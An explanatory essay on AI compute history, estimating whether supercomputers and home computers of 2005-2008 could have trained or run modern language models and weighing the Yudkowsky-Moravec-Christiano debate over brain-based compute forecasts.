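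All these prices fall by a factor of 100 if training takes only as much computation as a human lifetime, 10^24 FLOP. About 18 Roadrunners could have done this in seven years, for $1.8 billion plus electricity. Together they would have been about as fast as all the supercomputers in the 2007 inventory combined.

### The cost of failed experiments

These figures cover one successful run by people who already know what to build, but real projects also include failed attempts. Carey estimates that AlphaGo Zero's final training run cost DeepMind about $3 million and the whole project between $3 million and $10 million, so preliminary experiments may have roughly tripled the cost. At that ratio, a GPT-2 project would have occupied BlueGene/L for about a year and a half.

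Anyone starting in 2005 would have needed many more experiments than that. DeepMind already knew from an earlier version of AlphaGo that its general approach worked. dynomight lists language-model techniques that people didn't yet have in 2005, including the transformer (the network design behind GPT-2), the Adam method for adjusting parameters, and modern ways of splitting text into pieces. Someone would have had to invent each of these and test whether it helped.

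Most researchers didn't have a BlueGene/L for such trials. A home computer at Moravec's rating would take about 3,000 years to do the arithmetic to train GPT-2, and three years for an experiment a thousandth of the size. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that progress by trial and error will be slow if every attempt at a model the size of a human brain costs $100 billion, unless lessons from something like a cockroach-sized brain carry over to a human-sized one.

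### Were ideas or hardware missing?

Brown and Fogelson argue in their MIT FutureTech post that hardware was the main obstacle for 70 years, because many essential ideas are old. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that statistics could predict what comes next in an English text. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957, and had discussed networks with many layers by 1962. Several people discovered early versions of backpropagation, the standard way to train such networks, long before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. In 1990, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr complained that slow computers were keeping neural networks small.

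With more computing power, Brown and Fogelson think, researchers would have found the remaining ideas sooner. Good results would have shown them which approaches were promising and attracted more people and money. The training data also depended on cheap hardware, because the internet filled up with text only once hundreds of millions of people owned computers. For ENIAC, the 1940s machine, their method gives a price of about $9 billion trillion for a Claude-sized model, some 70 million times the world's annual output. That is roughly 700 billion times the 2012 price. (They print 719 trillion, which doesn't match their own two prices.)

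Epoch AI supports part of this in a summary of Cotra's report, noting that many methods behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power.

Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten disagrees, because newer algorithms also beat older ones on old machines. Researchers at the time would have used these algorithms if they had thought of them, so thinking of them must have been a large part of the difficulty. Stockfish fits this argument because it can play at Deep Blue's level on a 1994 PC. The commenter accepts that better algorithms may bring larger gains on modern hardware, which would give people more reason to look for them.

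Yudkowsky also doubts that extra hardware can make up for missing ideas. According to *Bio Anchors*, he challenged people to reach professional level at Go with the technology of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation AlphaGo used. He expected them to fail because he thought a bit more computation would not have made the older methods work.

Both sides can be partly right, because people may have needed a newer computer to discover a program that runs well on an old one. dynomight describes a loop in which cheaper computing lets more people try computationally demanding models, their results attract researchers and money, and these lead to better ideas. In the figures Alexander quotes for growth since 2020, the computation available for training grew 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency of the algorithms grew threefold. Ideas therefore contributed almost as much as hardware, which doesn't favour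 either side much.

A lack of ideas was a more immediate obstacle to training GPT-2 in 2005 than a lack of hardware. One existing machine was fast enough, but its owners wanted it for nuclear weapons research, and nobody knew that a huge language model would be worth building. dynomight contrasts this with the moon landings, where engineers in 1961 already understood the physics and could plan how to reach the goal. People working on language models in 2000 didn't know how to improve them, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be.

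dynomight separates knowledge from hardware by imagining that civilisation collapses and its descendants rebuild the technology of 2005, remembering only that 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a useful text model. dynomight thinks they would build one earlier than we did, which seems likely, because they could justify using a supercomputer for it. In 2012, $12 billion in today's money would have bought the computation for a Claude-sized model. Several governments and companies could have afforded that, but none had a reason to believe it would work.

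## Does an AI need as much computation as a brain?

An AI can probably do much of a person's intellectual work with less computation than the brain uses, by most estimates. A large language model released in October 2026 performs about 10^11 operations for each piece of a word it writes, so on BlueGene/L it could have written much faster than people talk. But people disagree about whether any such model is a general intelligence, and about whether the brain is a good guide to how much computation an AI needs.

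### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that nobody can learn much about an AI's hardware needs from the brain's, because the two may use computation in quite different ways. He compares computation with electric power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but predicting that general intelligence will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts sounds absurd, because people know that chips and neurons use energy differently. Yudkowsky thinks comparing operations per second would sound just as absurd to somebody who knew how a brain and an AI each use them.

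In his account, the date of the first general intelligence depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but nobody has a graph of the other two, and a mistake about either can ruin the forecast.

Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled enough builder could make a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to make up for its slowness by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can simulate 1,000 parallel steps by taking 1,000 steps in a row, but a parallel machine can't always do the reverse, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Synapses are also noisy, so exact arithmetic takes more synapses than transistors.

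He adds that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires, and he expects its "software" to be wasteful too. This point is weaker than his others because the energy figure, though it fits the range Carlsmith cites, measures energy per operation. A brain could use far too much energy on every spike and still use very few spikes for each thought.

### What Moravec predicted

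Yudkowsky's main example of a failed forecast is from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. As Yudkowsky reads it, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and so expected "strong AI" around the same time. Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached that speed, but strong AI did not appear then.

Several people replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that Moravec had predicted something else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted what he took to be the source. In it, Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 home computer to have it by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec's forecast for AI itself fell somewhere between those dates, with wide margins. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed Moravec's book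 and found predictions that personal computers would have human-equivalent computing power in 40 years, or about 2028, and that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50.

Gwern, a blogger who writes about AI, pointed to Moravec's 1998 paper, in which Moravec predicted cheap hardware in the 2020s. Gwern takes Moravec to mean that serious research can start only once researchers can afford the hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have revised his argument by 1998, after his earlier forecast had come to look less likely over the previous ten years.

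Moravec's own recollections support the critics. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million single-chip computers within about ten years. At the end of the 1970s he still thought a supercomputer could have enough power in about 20 years, if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s he thought even that was unlikely, and he predicted 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. Yudkowsky's criticism therefore fits Moravec's views in the 1970s better than those in *Mind Children*.

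The date of 2008 for the hardware is also wrong. According to Moravec, several supercomputers could do more than 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their speed at over 10^13, which was both cheaper and earlier than in the passage Christiano quotes. By November 2005, BlueGene/L ran at 28 times 10^13. A supercomputer first reached 10^15 in 2008, and that is a hundred times Moravec's 1988 figure.

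The history supports part of Yudkowsky's case. Machines with the estimated speed of a brain existed for years without anybody writing a generally intelligent program for them. But this counts against Moravec only if he expected such a program to appear as soon as the first of those machines did. Christiano thinks forecasts based on the brain have done fairly well compared with the alternatives, and he complains that Yudkowsky doesn't say what has worked better, even though his title calls the method a trick that never works.

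### The case for using the brain

The brain is the only known example of a general intelligence, so a good enough program should need no more computation than a brain does. Byrnes accepts this upper bound in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and describes two views on how efficient real AIs will be. Some people expect AIs to become far more efficient than brains, because evolution has no foresight and barely selected for skill at programming or inventing. Others expect AIs to stay far less efficient for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to reproduce.

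Byrnes mostly rejects the second opinion and has limited sympathy for the first. An AI could leave out functions such as smell, but he guesses that this would save only about half the computation. He is less sure how much depends on the hardware, since an algorithm that suits neurons may suit chips much better or much worse. For example, he thinks the cerebellum mainly compensates for how slowly neurons carry signals, so a chip wouldn't need one.

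There was also selection pressure for efficient brains, as Dettmers argued, because brains use so much energy. Jacob Cannell argues in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that the brain is at best already close to the physical limits for practical computers, and that chips are now approaching the same limits. This needn't contradict Yudkowsky's factor of half a million, because a practical computer needs more than the theoretical minimum energy for each bit it erases. Neither Cannell nor Yudkowsky shows how many operations a thought takes.

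Yudkowsky argues that if brain comparisons worked, the supercomputers of 1988 should have better matched the agility and eyesight of spiders. Moravec's later experience suggests a similar gap between hardware and ability. In 2004 his company was building vehicles that steered by sight using about 10^9 operations per second, which on his scale is the brainpower of a guppy. A guppy also has to feed, escape and mate, so the vehicles were probably doing only part of what their hardware allowed.

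Some tasks take far less computation than a comparison with the human brain suggests. Christiano said in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. In a rough check, Byrnes estimated that a network that plays at that level probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. Christiano thinks science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but says nobody knows how much better. An estimate of the brain's computation is thus a poor guide to the computation needed for skills that evolution never selected for, including many that people want from an AI.

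### A 2026 language model on BlueGene/L

Present AI systems allow a more direct test, because people can count the operations they use. The French company Mistral AI released its largest language model for download on 29 October 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. Part of the model is made up of 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts. Only four of them and one shared expert work on each step, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains.

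A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 52 × 10^9 ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

BlueGene/L could do 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s in November 2005. Suppose it spent only 10% of that on useful arithmetic, which is well below the 25% that MIT FutureTech assumed for training on an old supercomputer:

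(2.8 × 10^14 × 0.1) ÷ (1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 270 tokens per second

That is about 200 words a second, while people speak two or three. The calculation leaves out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which is small in a short conversation but could be large near the model's limit of a million tokens.

Memory would not have been a problem. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about one terabyte, and BlueGene/L at its largest probably had around 50 terabytes. Even at four bytes per parameter, the model would have fit on half of that machine and left most of that half's memory free.

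To write one token, the machine has to read all 52 billion active parameters. At 270 tokens a second and one byte per parameter, that comes to 1.4 × 10^13 bytes a second, or 140 megabytes a second for each of 100,000 processors. Memory chips of the time could supply several times as much. But the programmer would have to divide every expert among all the processors. Otherwise the few processors that held the chosen experts would do all the reading while the rest sat idle.

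The processors would also have to exchange results many times per token, because a language model passes each token through dozens of layers, one after another. If a token needed 200 exchanges of 10 microseconds each, the exchanges would take 2 milliseconds and the arithmetic would take nearly 4, so the speed would fall to about 175 tokens a second. If each exchange took ten times as long, the speed would still be about 40 tokens a second, many times faster than speech.

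BlueGene/L cost $290 million. If it had generated 270 tokens a second for seven years, that would come to about $4,900 per million tokens, excluding electricity, compared with the $2.10 Mistral AI charges now. Most people would still charge more than $4,900 to write the equivalent, about 750,000 words.

Mistral Large 4 needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s to produce four tokens a second, a brisk speaking speed. That is 1/250 of the optimistic estimate for matching a brain (10^14 FLOP/s) and 1/2,500 of the central estimate (10^15). Moravec came closer in his exchange with Hanson, where he wrote that unconscious human intuition takes "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". The model reaches one teraop (10^12 operations per second) at about ten tokens a second, and its parameters fill about one terabyte.

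Comparing a model with a brain at speaking speed can understate the computation the model needs, though. Many language models write out long stretches of working before they answer, while a person does much of this silently. If a model writes 100 tokens of working for every token of its answer, answering at speaking speed takes about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, nearly half the optimistic brain estimate.

### The same test on a home computer

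A home computer at Moravec's rating could do 10^10 operations per second, or 10^9 at 10% use. At the lower rate, the arithmetic for one token from Mistral Large 4 would take 104 seconds. The parameters wouldn't fit in memory, so the computer would also have to read them from hard disks. Reading the 52 gigabytes needed for each token would take nearly nine minutes at 100 megabytes a second. A paragraph of 100 words would take about 19 hours.

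Much smaller models exist. The smallest in Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* family has 3 billion parameters, and others have 8 billion and 14 billion. The table assumes that every parameter is active and takes up one byte, and that both machines use 10% of their speed for useful arithmetic.

| Model | Memory | BlueGene/L, November 2005 | Home computer, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 3 GB | 4,700 tokens a second | 6 seconds per token |
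| 8 billion parameters | 8 GB | 1,750 tokens a second | 16 seconds per token |
| 14 billion parameters | 14 GB | 1,000 tokens a second | 28 seconds per token |

A well-equipped PC of 2008 could have held the smallest of these models in memory, and also the 8-billion-parameter model if each parameter were stored in half a byte. Either model would have taken from about an hour to a few hours to write a short email.

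These small models can solve some hard problems. According to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*, Mistral reports that the 14-billion-parameter version scored 85% on AIME-25, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for strong school students. If a solution takes 10,000 tokens, the home computer would need more than three days per problem. Hall's $500 worth of graphics cards from 2009 would need about 23 minutes at 10% of their rated speed, but he would probably have had to buy several times as many to get enough memory.

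### Do such models count as general intelligence?

So BlueGene/L could probably have run a leading open language model of 2026 if someone had been able to supply the parameters. It is much less clear whether that would have amounted to running a general intelligence.

The best argument that these models qualify is their range. Mistral Large 4 takes in both text and images, and Mistral reports that it handles more than 160 languages and does well at programming and at defending against cyberattacks. No single person can do all that, and on its model card, Chinese open models score even higher on the Intelligence Index, a combined test score from the company Artificial Analysis. If the standard is an ordinary person's performance on written tasks, one could reasonably say that such models have met it.

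But according to news.at, all the published test results for Mistral Large 4 come from Mistral itself. High test scores also don't show that a model can do a whole job. The updated version of Cotra's forecast that Alexander discussed in 2026 predicts AGI in 2030, which implies that its author didn't think AGI had already arrived.

Byrnes thinks AIs fall furthest short of people when they don't already know how to do a task and have to figure it out. His standard for human-level AI is the ability to invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, and in 2023 he was quite confident that meeting it would take important new ideas. He thought a bigger language model might pass the easier test used on Metaculus without them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which standard to use. Byrnes's is stricter than the definition of general intelligence used here, since most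 people couldn't meet it.

Others thought that language models were missing something more basic. lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, argued that people had enough data and hardware but lacked at least one major theoretical insight, because nobody knew how mammal brains work. The blogger didn't believe that more hardware would bring existing algorithms to human level. Donald Hobson replied that either better algorithms on existing hardware or existing algorithms on more hardware might reach it. Progress since then has come from both better algorithms and more hardware, so it hasn't shown whether the insight lsusr described is necessary.

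A common complaint is that a language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn a job over months as an employee does. Fixing this needn't require a much faster computer. With the usual training method, a version of Mistral Large 4 that learned from every token would need about three times as much arithmetic as one with fixed parameters, and BlueGene/L could still have processed about 90 tokens a second. Nobody knows yet whether this kind of learning would be good enough, or whether a general intelligence needs a different sort of program whose computing requirements can't yet be calculated.

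### How quickly better algorithms reduce the cost

Programmers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. An older OpenAI figure, which Byrnes quotes, was a 44-fold reduction over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models was about threefold a year. Estimates from December 2025 were higher, one at about sixfold a year and another between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

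Extrapolating these rates back to 2008 is useless for estimating how much more computation the same result would have taken with that year's algorithms, unless somebody can show that one of the rates held throughout. Over 18 years, 1.7-fold a year multiplies to about 17,000, threefold to about 400 million, sixfold to 10^14, and 60-fold to 10^32. That spread is far wider than the whole range of estimates for the brain.

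There may also be no fixed amount of computation that a general intelligence needs. Mark Xu, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, suggests that extra computation improves each algorithm within a certain range but helps very little beyond it. In his view, new algorithms are better mainly because they can use more computation. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that replied with stock phrases, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. If they couldn't, no amount of hardware would make up for the difference between the programs.

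In chess, whether hardware or software matters more depends on the level of play being considered. Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with the modern program Stockfish 8. Modern software could have cut the spending on computation needed to win that championship to about a fiftieth, while modern hardware could have cut it to less than a thousandth, which makes hardware look far more important. But software matters much more for reaching the level that programs played at in 2015, because the old algorithms barely improve when run on modern machines.

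Carl Shulman argues in the same discussion that forecasters should still focus mostly on hardware, since computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and human work on AI by only a few. Like Brown and Fogelson, he thinks faster machines also help researchers find better algorithms. Kosoy objects that a steady amount of human work still produces steadily better algorithms. If Shulman is right, much of the progress in algorithms since 2008 depended on faster computers. That would be another reason not to assume that algorithms would have improved at the same rate in earlier decades, regardless of hardware.

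The published rates also mostly describe the computation needed to train a system rather than to run it. A lab trying to match an existing system can study it and even train a small model on a large one's answers, but nobody in 2008 had such a system to copy.

The computation needed to run a mind may still fall a long way. Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run a general intelligence on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a processor from 1982. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim. He cites an objection to the second, that even a few operations on every pixel of a live video feed would exceed the 286's clock speed. The chip also can't address more than 16 megabytes of memory, and he doubts that this can hold enough knowledge to do what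 people do.
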